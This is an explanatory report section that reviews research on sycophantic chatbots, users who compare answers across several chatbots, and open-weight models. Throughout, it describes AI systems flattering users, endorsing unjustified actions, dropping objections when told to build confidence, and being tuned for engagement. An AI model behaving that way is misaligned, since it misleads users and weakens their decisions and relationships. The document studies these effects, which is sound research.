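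Jaquiery's own experiments tested how people judge an adviser when politics and self-image are not involved and nobody tells them who was right. In one of them, participants decided which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, a task hard enough that they were right about 71% of the time. One adviser was right 80% of the time and another 60%. The better adviser agreed with participants on about 63% of trials (0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2) and the worse one on about 54%, so agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. Participants' own accuracy rose by about three percentage points after they heard the better adviser and did not clearly change after they heard the worse one.

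People who rely on agreement to judge advisers are easy to mislead, because an adviser who merely repeats their answer agrees 100% of the time and adds nothing. Pescetelli and Yeung compared equally accurate advisers and found that participants who got no feedback were influenced more by advisers who agreed with them more often. Building on this work, Jaquiery predicted that people without feedback would choose an agreeing adviser even over a more accurate one, while people with feedback would choose the more accurate adviser.

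In a laboratory experiment reported in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, however, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova found that advisers could not increase demand for their advice by agreeing with what people already believed. Agreement also hardly affected participants' opinion of the advice. This counts against Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, in which agreement makes an adviser look like an expert. The advice influenced participants' guesses whatever they thought of its quality. Perhaps people look for agreement mainly when the decision is their own and they already have a favourite, as in Gordon and Schweitzer's studies.

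### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

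After the live chats, people who had used the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had used the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The differences were larger for the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for making amends. Neither effect changed when the reply was friendlier or when participants were told that a person had written it, although they trusted the reply more when they believed it came from a person.

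In the live chats, participants also rated the supportive chatbot's replies as better, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

The critical chatbot's instructions make this conclusion less secure. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whatever the user had done, one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned as much as a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The supportive chatbot was at least realistic,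 because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did at the time.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, added the missing neutral group in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They made a neutral chatbot by passing each reply through the model a second time to remove any praise or agreement. They also built a challenging chatbot that questioned the user's reasoning.

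In a three-week trial, 1,364 people either talked to one of these chatbots twelve times or used none. For the conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with their social life averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

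These effects are small, and several other feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group, no less humble about them, and spent no less time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Part of what Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the accusing chatbot making people more contrite. The studies used different measures, though, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

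Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants compare the chatbots by describing a personal problem to all three, in random order and without labels, for three exchanges each. When asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

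This experiment is the closest of these to shopping across models, and it suggests that a supportive chatbot would attract users from a neutral one. But nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two, even though every participant had heard the supportive replies. Participants were also choosing whom they wanted to talk to, and a person may enjoy talking to one adviser but act on another's advice.

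### Economic decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, as most researchers expect. The experiment had 1,510 American participants and drew on the same 30 decisions that the pair later used to compare 102 models. Each participant faced ten decisions, most with real money at stake, and first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the decision, they then chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or had no chat. Then they made their final choice.

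Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher number, such as more money in the stock fund, ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a lower one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee showed some sign of widening. On questions with a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

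The ordinary chatbot flattered its users, and about 62% of the points it raised supported their leaning, but the other 38% opposed it. People who decided without a chatbot may not have thought of those objections. In the more sycophantic version, the supporting share rose to 77%, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The extra flattery therefore removed nearly all of the narrowing, but it didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

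Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When told to assume this, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0% predicted a narrowing as large as the real one. The survey mentioned sycophancy just before the prediction question, which may have encouraged the mistake.

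Participants showed no preference for more flattery. After each chat they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of them. On average 65% wanted the same one, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. The *p*-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about three points. This is too weak to show that people dislike extra flattery, but it counts against any strong attraction to it. The model made a larger difference, with the share who wanted the same chatbot again 5.6 points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o.

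Before each decision, people could also ask to discuss it with the chatbot in place of a later chat, again with a small chance that the request would count. They asked more often about complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less often about moral ones. They showed no sign of saving their chats for decisions where the chatbot narrowed the gap less.

### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know chatbots flatter them and discount the praise accordingly. Suppose the evidence behind a chatbot's reply supports a mark of 4 out of 10 for the founder's plan, and the founder has learned that chatbots add about 2. The chatbot gives the plan a 6, and the founder subtracts 2 and arrives at the correct mark of 4. If a more sycophantic version adds 3.5 and gives the plan a 7.5, the founder still subtracts 2 and ends up with 5.5, so only the flattery the founder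 didn't expect does harm.

Some of the results fit this account. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, as expected if people subtracted only the usual amount. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more for people who used AI at least weekly and so had more practice interpreting its answers. Within the ordinary chats, choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a greater share of opposing points. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the extra minutes of reflection explained the narrowing, or that praise made criticism easier to accept. These comparisons are correlational, since the researchers did not randomly assign features such as the number of facts in a chat.

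Other experiments give reasons to doubt that people make enough allowance for an adviser's bias in their favour. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and someone who believes a reply is impartial has no reason to discount it. Support also had more effect on participants when they saw the adviser as more objective.

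Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people can notice flattery and trust the adviser anyway. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as much more trustworthy and convincing. Chat records supported the sycophancy ratings. ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of its conversations, and human advisers did so in 47% of theirs. People also rated advisers as less manipulative the more sycophantic they seemed.

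Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be due to chance. A high opinion of an adviser doesn't always change what people do, although Maier and colleagues had too few participants to rule out a modest effect.

They also found that the advice moved towards what the user wanted. When they put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A person who wanted to keep most of the money didn't need to try a second chatbot, because the first one's suggestions already left them about £60 on average.

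If people do subtract a usual amount of flattery, they would misread the ratings of the first company to remove it. Its chatbot would give the founder's plan an honest 4, and a founder used to flattery would subtract 2 and read it as a 2. Users would need time to learn to take this chatbot's ratings at face value. Subtracting also doesn't protect against shopping. Suppose three chatbots give the plan a 5, a 6 and an 8. If the founder keeps only the 8 and subtracts 2, the plan gets a 6, whereas subtracting 2 from the average of all three would give 4.3.

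### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether people want sycophantic advice, but they compared different versions of it.

| Experiment | Subject | Versions compared | Measure of preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A real quarrel | Supports the user or condemns them | Rated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher for the supportive version |
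| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | A personal problem | Supportive, neutral or challenging | Which one people would most want to continue with | 54.6% chose the supportive version |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Same or different chatbot later, carried out for 1% of people | 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic version |

All three results could be true of the same person. Someone might prefer support to both condemnation and neutrality, but not want more support than today's chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have found the level users like best. If so, a company would gain little by adding flattery but could lose users by removing it.

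The topic probably matters too. People in a quarrel may want comfort, while people paid for correct answers have a reason to want information. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same narrowing in moral decisions as in others, but their moral decisions mostly concerned splitting money with strangers or supporting a policy, and none involved a rift with a relative. They say flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

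The measures also differ in whether an answer has consequences for the participant. Rating a chatbot as likely to be useful again has none. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a small chance of being held to their choice, which gave them slightly more reason to answer carefully, though some may have ignored it because it was so small.

The studies also measured harm against different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot with people who had no advice, so they could test whether ordinary AI advice changes decisions at all. Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice. Their experiments show that a supportive chatbot leaves people less willing to apologise than a critical one does, but not whether it leaves them less willing than thinking about the quarrel on their own would.

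A candid chatbot would support a user who was right and correct one who was wrong, and none of the three experiments tested such a chatbot against an ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' critical version condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version withheld agreement even from people who deserved it, and their challenging version looked for flaws in everyone's reasoning. In the two-firm game, the case for a common standard depended on whether users leave a company that offers a candid chatbot, and these experiments give only indirect evidence about that.

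### An experiment on shopping itself

None of these experiments let a person who disliked an answer ask the same question again, or take it to another chatbot, and then act on whichever reply they preferred. He and colleagues had participants choose a bot before seeing any verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues required participants to try all three chatbots, whether or not they were satisfied with the first. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could ask for a different chatbot, but they got it for a different decision.

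A direct test could use old business plans, half of which succeeded and half of which failed. Each participant would estimate one plan's chance of success and earn money for accuracy. Some would also receive a bonus if their plan had succeeded, and others if it had failed. The bonus would give participants a reason to hope for one outcome, but believing in that outcome wouldn't help them earn it.

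Participants would state their estimate before asking a chatbot about the plan. One group would get a single reply. Another could regenerate the reply or switch among five chatbots as often as they liked. A third could do the same but would also see a running list of every reply. The researchers could prepare the replies in advance so that each chatbot judges 70% of plans correctly and its errors are independent of the others'. They would then know how much evidence each reply provides.

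The researchers would then compare how often people ask again after a welcome reply and after an unwelcome one. If people were only checking, those hoping for success and those hoping for failure would ask again equally often after the same reply. But stopping at a welcome answer is harmless if people still count the earlier ones, so the final estimates matter more. With even odds at the start, two noes followed by a yes should leave an estimate of 30%. A participant who hoped for success and answers 70% has in effect counted only the yes. If the running list brings that answer down towards 30%, forgetting was part of the cause. If it doesn't, the participant probably saw the noes and chose to disregard them.

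The same experiment could test the effect of one candid model. For half of the participants who are free to switch, the researchers would replace one of the five chatbots with a version that never approves an unsound plan. They could then count how many people still rely on undeserved approval, and how many stop after the candid chatbot rejects their plan.

Finally, each participant could pick one reply to show to a second person, who would play the bank and decide whether to lend. Half the banks would see only that reply, and the other half would also learn how many replies the participant had collected and how many were noes.

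## How many people use several chatbots

Making one model more candid helps people who ask only that model the most, so its value depends on how many such people there are. Published figures for the share of chatbot users who use only one range from 18% to 86%, mainly because the sources define use differently and survey different groups.

The highest figure comes from Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief by a company that tracks mobile apps. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of Americans with chatbot apps used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times within a month. Its earlier count, which included apps opened just once, showed more people using several.

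The five-times rule would miss the founder, who asked the second and third chatbots one question each. An app count would also miss questions that people type into a browser. Some apps give access to several companies' models, so a person can sometimes shop across models without opening a second app. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) looked at four popular apps and found that each used a different mix of models.

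*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports the lowest figure. Of 170 people who listed the chatbots they had actively used in the past six months, 82.4% named two or more and 52.9% named three or more. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through Reddit forums about AI and similar communities. Nearly 80% of their respondents used a chatbot daily and more than a quarter were software developers, so they probably try more chatbots than most people.

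### What representative surveys add

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults on which chatbots they ever use. The most common were ChatGPT (44% of adults), Gemini (24%) and Microsoft's Copilot (17%). The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, and only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses a little over two.

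In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The percentages for each service add up to 85%, and about 50% of adults used at least one, so users averaged about 1.7 services each. It could be that 70% of users used two services and the rest used one, or that a smaller group used many.

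By May 2026, 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). PPC Land gives the same survey's figures for ChatGPT (43%) and Gemini (38%). Together these exceed 65% by 16 points, so at least 16% of adults, or about a quarter of all users, must have used both.

However, many people who say they use Gemini haven't gone to it with a question. When Ipsos asked how they had used it, only 39% said they had opened Gemini itself and typed something into a chat, while 47% had seen an AI summary above Google's search results. For Copilot, 42% had gone to the chatbot and 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word. If Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI count only when people went to the chatbot itself, the average falls from 1.7 services to about 1.2. (It would be somewhat higher if people who had only seen summaries no longer counted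 as users.)

Zou (2026), who works at a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American chatbot users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant. In the past month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. But only about 43% named different assistants as their main choice for different kinds of task.

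Most users have therefore probably tried a second chatbot, but only between 14% (Apptopia) and 43% (Zou) regularly rely on more than one.

### Using two chatbots without shopping

The people in Zou's 43% give different jobs to different chatbots. Claude, for example, is the main assistant for 33% of people who use AI for coding but only 7% of users overall. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans dinners with ChatGPT uses two chatbots but may never ask both the same question.

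People who ask two models the same question may be looking for mistakes. In the diary study *One Is Not Enough*, ten regular users of several models recorded 129 uses over four days. One participant pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT and asked what it thought, hoping to start a debate. Another asked Gemini for evidence to support ChatGPT's claims, then asked ChatGPT to check that evidence. Both were inviting objections, which someone shopping for a favourable answer tries to avoid.

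Several participants compared models mainly at work and discussed personal matters with only one familiar chatbot. One used ChatGPT for emotional support as well as for reports because "it already knows what I mean". If this is common, people ask only one model many of the questions where they most want a yes. But the study had only ten participants, all in their twenties and most of them students or professionals in technology and design, which is too few to establish that.

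Most people also use AI too little to shop much between models. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of those who had used AI in the past week had done so on only one day. 62% said they had done just one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most, though one of those tasks could have been asking about a lease.

### Trying again with the same chatbot

Chatbot companies can see when a user asks for another reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines the retry rate as the share of replies that users regenerate at least once. The study used 50 million partial conversations from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The data included whether the user had asked for a new reply.

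Irvine and colleagues assume that a regenerated reply was neither satisfactory nor engaging. This is reasonable for an entertainment app, where users may retry because a reply is dull, but it doesn't distinguish bad answers from unwelcome ones. Suppose a chatbot assesses 1,000 business plans. It misreads 100 of them, and users regenerate 50 of those replies. Another 450 replies are competent but disappointing, and users regenerate 45 of those. The log then contains 95 retries, but the same total could come from 90 mistakes and 5 disappointments. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what each reply said, whether it was any good and what the user had hoped for.

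Rewording a prompt is just as ambiguous. Three participants in *One Is Not Enough* sometimes blamed a poor result on their own prompt and rewrote it instead of changing models. One, a computer science student, supplied more test cases until the model's work met the requirements. This is a sensible way to write code, because the tests show whether it works. A founder who rewrites a question after each "no" may sincerely believe the earlier wording was unclear, but has no such test to show when to stop.

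Irvine and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies people would find engaging, using signals such as whether the user kept talking or asked for another reply. The chatbot then generated several replies to each message and showed the user only the one with the highest score, so the company was in effect shopping on the user's behalf. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and in tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention rose by more than 30%.

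This experiment measured whether real users return to a model optimised to please them, which El and Zou could not measure with simulated audiences. Users did return, but they had come for entertainment, and a story character can be engaging without agreeing with them. The model was also small and predated ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's chatbots.

### Fact-checks on X

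On the social network X, users can tag a chatbot in a reply and ask whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied these requests to Perplexity and Grok, which is built into X. The latest version of the study includes 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). Indicator reported that "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X added it.

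The people who asked Grok were disproportionately Republican, and those who asked Perplexity were disproportionately Democratic. This is evidence that politics affects which AI people ask, as it did in the earlier experiment with two fact-checking bots.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok's users lean Republican and Perplexity's lean Democratic, but more Democrats could still use Grok than Perplexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 Republicans and 400 Democrats ask Grok, while 40 Republicans and 60 Democrats ask Perplexity.

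The study also doesn't show that anyone tried a second bot after an unwelcome verdict, because it compares two groups of users and doesn't follow one person's requests in order. Grok also wasn't a reliable source of favourable verdicts for the Republicans who preferred it. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. In the latest version, the model Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

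Asking the other bot would sometimes have produced the opposite verdict. In the earlier version, one bot called a post true and the other called it false for 13.6% of the posts that both rated. Wack and Warren ran a similar check on more recent requests by having a Perplexity model judge posts on which Grok had already given a verdict. When the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. A person who disliked a clear verdict from Grok would therefore have got the opposite one from Perplexity roughly once in every five or six tries.

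It is also hard to know which verdict a user wanted. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and treat them as signs of doubt about the post. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. About half of these users would have been disappointed if all of them had hoped to see the post debunked, but some will have hoped it was true. An AI model also classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question, and some of the people who sent these were only mocking whoever wrote the post.

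Fact-checks on X are often meant for other readers too, like the printout the founder takes to the bank. But on X the request and the verdict are both public, and anyone who doubts the verdict can put the same question to the other bot.

### How users reacted to changes in GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 produced conflicting signs of what users want. Before the release, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, according to a passage that Willison quotes. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

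Complaints followed quickly. Axios' *AI sycophancy* describes Reddit users comparing examples of ChatGPT praising people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that the model "glazes too much", meaning it flatters. In Willison's favourite example, ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius", and the user posted the reply online as a joke.

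Both reactions may be genuine. A compliment can be pleasant in one conversation and tiresome or alarming after twenty, and OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The people who posted examples had also noticed the flattery, and users who took it at face value had no reason to complain. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, so the episode doesn't show how many users would have left because of the flattery.

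In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o's most flattering version before these protests. Users may have missed the model's warmth, style or familiarity, which a candid model could also have. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to one model, but they don't show how many moved to a rival.

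ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia figures in Fortune (2026), while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. These figures don't link the change to flattery or candour. Rivals released many new models and features that year, and a company's share can fall in a growing market even if none of its users leave.

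Some evidence suggests other motives. Comscore (2026) attributes Claude's growth in early 2026 partly to trust in the brand and to the attention Anthropic received for its public position on limits to how its models may be used. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, the most common frustrations were invented facts and content filtering. Invented facts might make people welcome a more candid model, and filtering might lead them to look for a more permissive one.

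People who take up a second chatbot also don't usually leave the first. Apptopia compared how much time people spent in their existing app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. ChatGPT users who added Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT, but Claude users who added ChatGPT, and Grok users who added either, spent more time in their original app. There was no comparison group, and people may download a second chatbot at a time when they are becoming more interested in AI in general. Still, a company seems to lose less when a user tries a rival than it did in the earlier two-firm game, where users switched for good.

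### An estimate of what one candid model changes

Suppose every model approves unsound plans 50% of the time, and one developer lowers its own model's rate to 10%. Suppose also that everyone with several apps shops, asking each app once and relying on any yes. By the formula for independent answers, the ecosystem agreement rate falls from 50% to 10% for people who use only the changed model, from 75% to 55% for those who also use one other app, and from 87.5% to 77.5% for those who also use two others.

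The falls are therefore 40, 20 and 10 points. With Apptopia's shares, the average is

0.86 × 40 + 0.11 × 20 + 0.03 × 10 = 36.9 points

So the developer keeps more than nine-tenths of the 40-point reduction it would achieve if nobody shopped across models. This result depends on which measure of how many people use several chatbots is right.

| Source of the shares | One chatbot | Two | Three or more | Average fall |
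|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | 86% | 11% | 3% | 37 points |
| Zou, counting everyone who splits tasks as using two | 57% | 43% | – | 31 points |
| Awan and colleagues | 17.6% | 29.5% | 52.9% | 18 points |

Even if everyone used as many chatbots as the enthusiasts in Awan and colleagues' survey, and everyone shopped among them for a favourable answer, one developer's change would still lower the chance of an undeserved yes by 18 percentage points.

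Apptopia's shares need a small correction. A person with three apps counts as a user of three models, so people with several apps make up a larger share of any one model's users than of the market as a whole. If all apps were equally popular, about 74% of a model's users would have only that app, 19% would have two and 8% three, and the average fall would be 34 points.

Resampling shrinks the estimate much faster for people with several apps. If people with two apps ask each of them three times, and every answer is independent, their chance of a yes falls only from 98% to 91%. For people with one app, a little resampling makes the developer's change matter more. With three tries, their chance of a yes falls from 87.5% to 27%, a drop of 60 points. The drop doesn't go below 40 points until the ninth try, and by the twentieth it is about 12. If the model gives the same verdict every time, as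 many nearly do, resampling leaves the drop at 40 points.

Shoppers may be the people who most want a yes, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that one in ten users with an unsound plan is determined to go ahead and asks six chatbots, while the others behave as in the first estimate. The chance of a yes still falls by about 33 points on average, but for the determined tenth it falls only from 98.4% to 97.2%. If they are also the only ones who would sign a lease because a chatbot approved, the developer has prevented hardly any bad leases.

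On some topics, though, people who want a yes may get one from the first chatbot they ask. In figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A more candid model would give these users a frank answer to their first question, and some would then try another chatbot. The number of people who shop around now may therefore be a poor guide to how many would if models were more candid.

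The estimate also assumes that nobody leaves the changed model. If a quarter of the people who use only that model switched permanently to a rival, the switchers' chance of an undeserved yes would return to 50%, and the average fall would shrink from 37 points to about 28.

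## Open-weight models and user instructions

Suppose every company that runs a popular chatbot agreed to make its model candid. One objection is that open-weight models would defeat the agreement. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Anyone with the skill can retrain the model to be more agreeable, and anyone can use the result to build a chatbot for founders who lack that skill.

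Sharing a model's weights is irreversible, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says. Websites can delete the copies they host, which deters casual users, but a developer can't make people install a corrected version. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within days because it controlled the model. If it had released the weights, people who liked the update could still be using it.

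A downloaded copy of a candid model also stays as it is, whereas the hosted chatbots in Vasilyev's test changed within a month without notice. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, used open-weight models partly to keep them fixed over 1.2 million trials. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour. Any agreement on candour would need such checks.

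Retraining changes how agreeable a model is, though perhaps not by much unless that is the goal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small open-weight model from Meta with an automated judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose 20 qualities that such judges tend to confuse with agreement. After training, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge and 36.9% under judges that rewarded the opposite qualities. The gap was still growing when training stopped, and someone trying to build a flattering model could presumably widen it much further.

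New services are also easy to find. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla, 79% of developers who were adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. Of those using open models, 51% had a live product built with them, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

### How many people reach open-weight models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of the main open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. This figure does not measure the number of users, because automated software downloads the same model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve all its customers from that copy. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

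*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that by late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. The investor Tunguz reports 69.1% in a later snapshot. But OpenRouter's customers choose a model by name, which most chatbot users never do. The figures also count text rather than people. One programming request often contains more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a few busy developers can outweigh many founders.

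Besides ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, the Pew Research Center survey of American adults covered Meta AI (used by 14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%), according to The Next Web (2026). A company hosts each of these seven chatbots and sets its default behaviour, whatever the underlying model.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that running a model at home can take a powerful computer and some expertise. But companies also offer cheap online access to open-weight models, and a founder who uses one of those services is again the customer of a company that could sign an agreement. Only people who run their own copies are entirely outside such an agreement.

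Quality is not much of a barrier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. Even a year's lag would hardly matter to a founder who wants praise, because GPT-4o was already giving a lot of it in April 2025, though it would matter to one who wants a careful check of the rent.

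### Are open-weight models more sycophantic?

The largest direct comparison suggests that they are. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight and eight closed models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in new conversations, adding only that the user leaned the other way, and counted how often the verdict flipped.

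| Family | Access | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Open-weight | 40% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 35% |
| Gemma (Google) | Open-weight | 30% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Closed | 12% |
| Gemini (Google) | Closed | 11% |

Openness is probably not the cause. The open-weight models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the Qwen and Gemma models dated from 2024, while the closed models included releases from 2026. More capable models flipped less often, so the table partly compares weak models with strong ones. Two of the open-weight models did as well as the closed group. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 flipped on 51.7% of verdicts and the middle version on 8.1%, though both are open-weight. The family average implies about 30% for the largest version, so size doesn't explain everything either. Some flips were also reasonable, since the topics had no right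 answer and a person's preference can be relevant to whether a choice is good for them.

Closed models also differ widely from one another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose by 0.3 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, both closed models. The increases for the two open-weight models in the test fell between those figures.

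In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open-weight models from successive stages of training to find where sycophancy arises. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a claim included with the question, and did so more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version trained further to act as an assistant gave up correct answers more often than the text-predicting version it came from. Developers of closed models use the same kind of training, so a developer's choices at this stage probably matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

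### Telling a chatbot to agree

The founder can get a yes much more easily by telling an ordinary chatbot, "You're my business partner and you believe in this plan," than by using an open-weight model. Many chatbots also let users choose a personality or save instructions that apply to every conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows how much one instruction can affect a chatbot. Their more sycophantic chatbot differed from the ordinary one only in being asked to build participants' confidence. The table gives the chance that the chatbot mentioned a given point, calculated from their estimates.

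| Chatbot | Supporting point, first reply | Opposing point, first reply | Supporting point, whole chat | Opposing point, whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 20% | 40% | 26% |
| Told to build confidence | 42% | 8% | 45% | 15% |

The instruction mainly removed objections. If the high rent were one of these objections, the founder would have about a one in five chance of reading about it in an ordinary first reply and about one in twelve after the instruction. Some objections came back later in the conversation.

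A founder gets more support by adding a sentence to one chatbot's instructions than by trying all the others. None of the 102 models on the market, including those from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, sided with users as much as a chatbot given that sentence.

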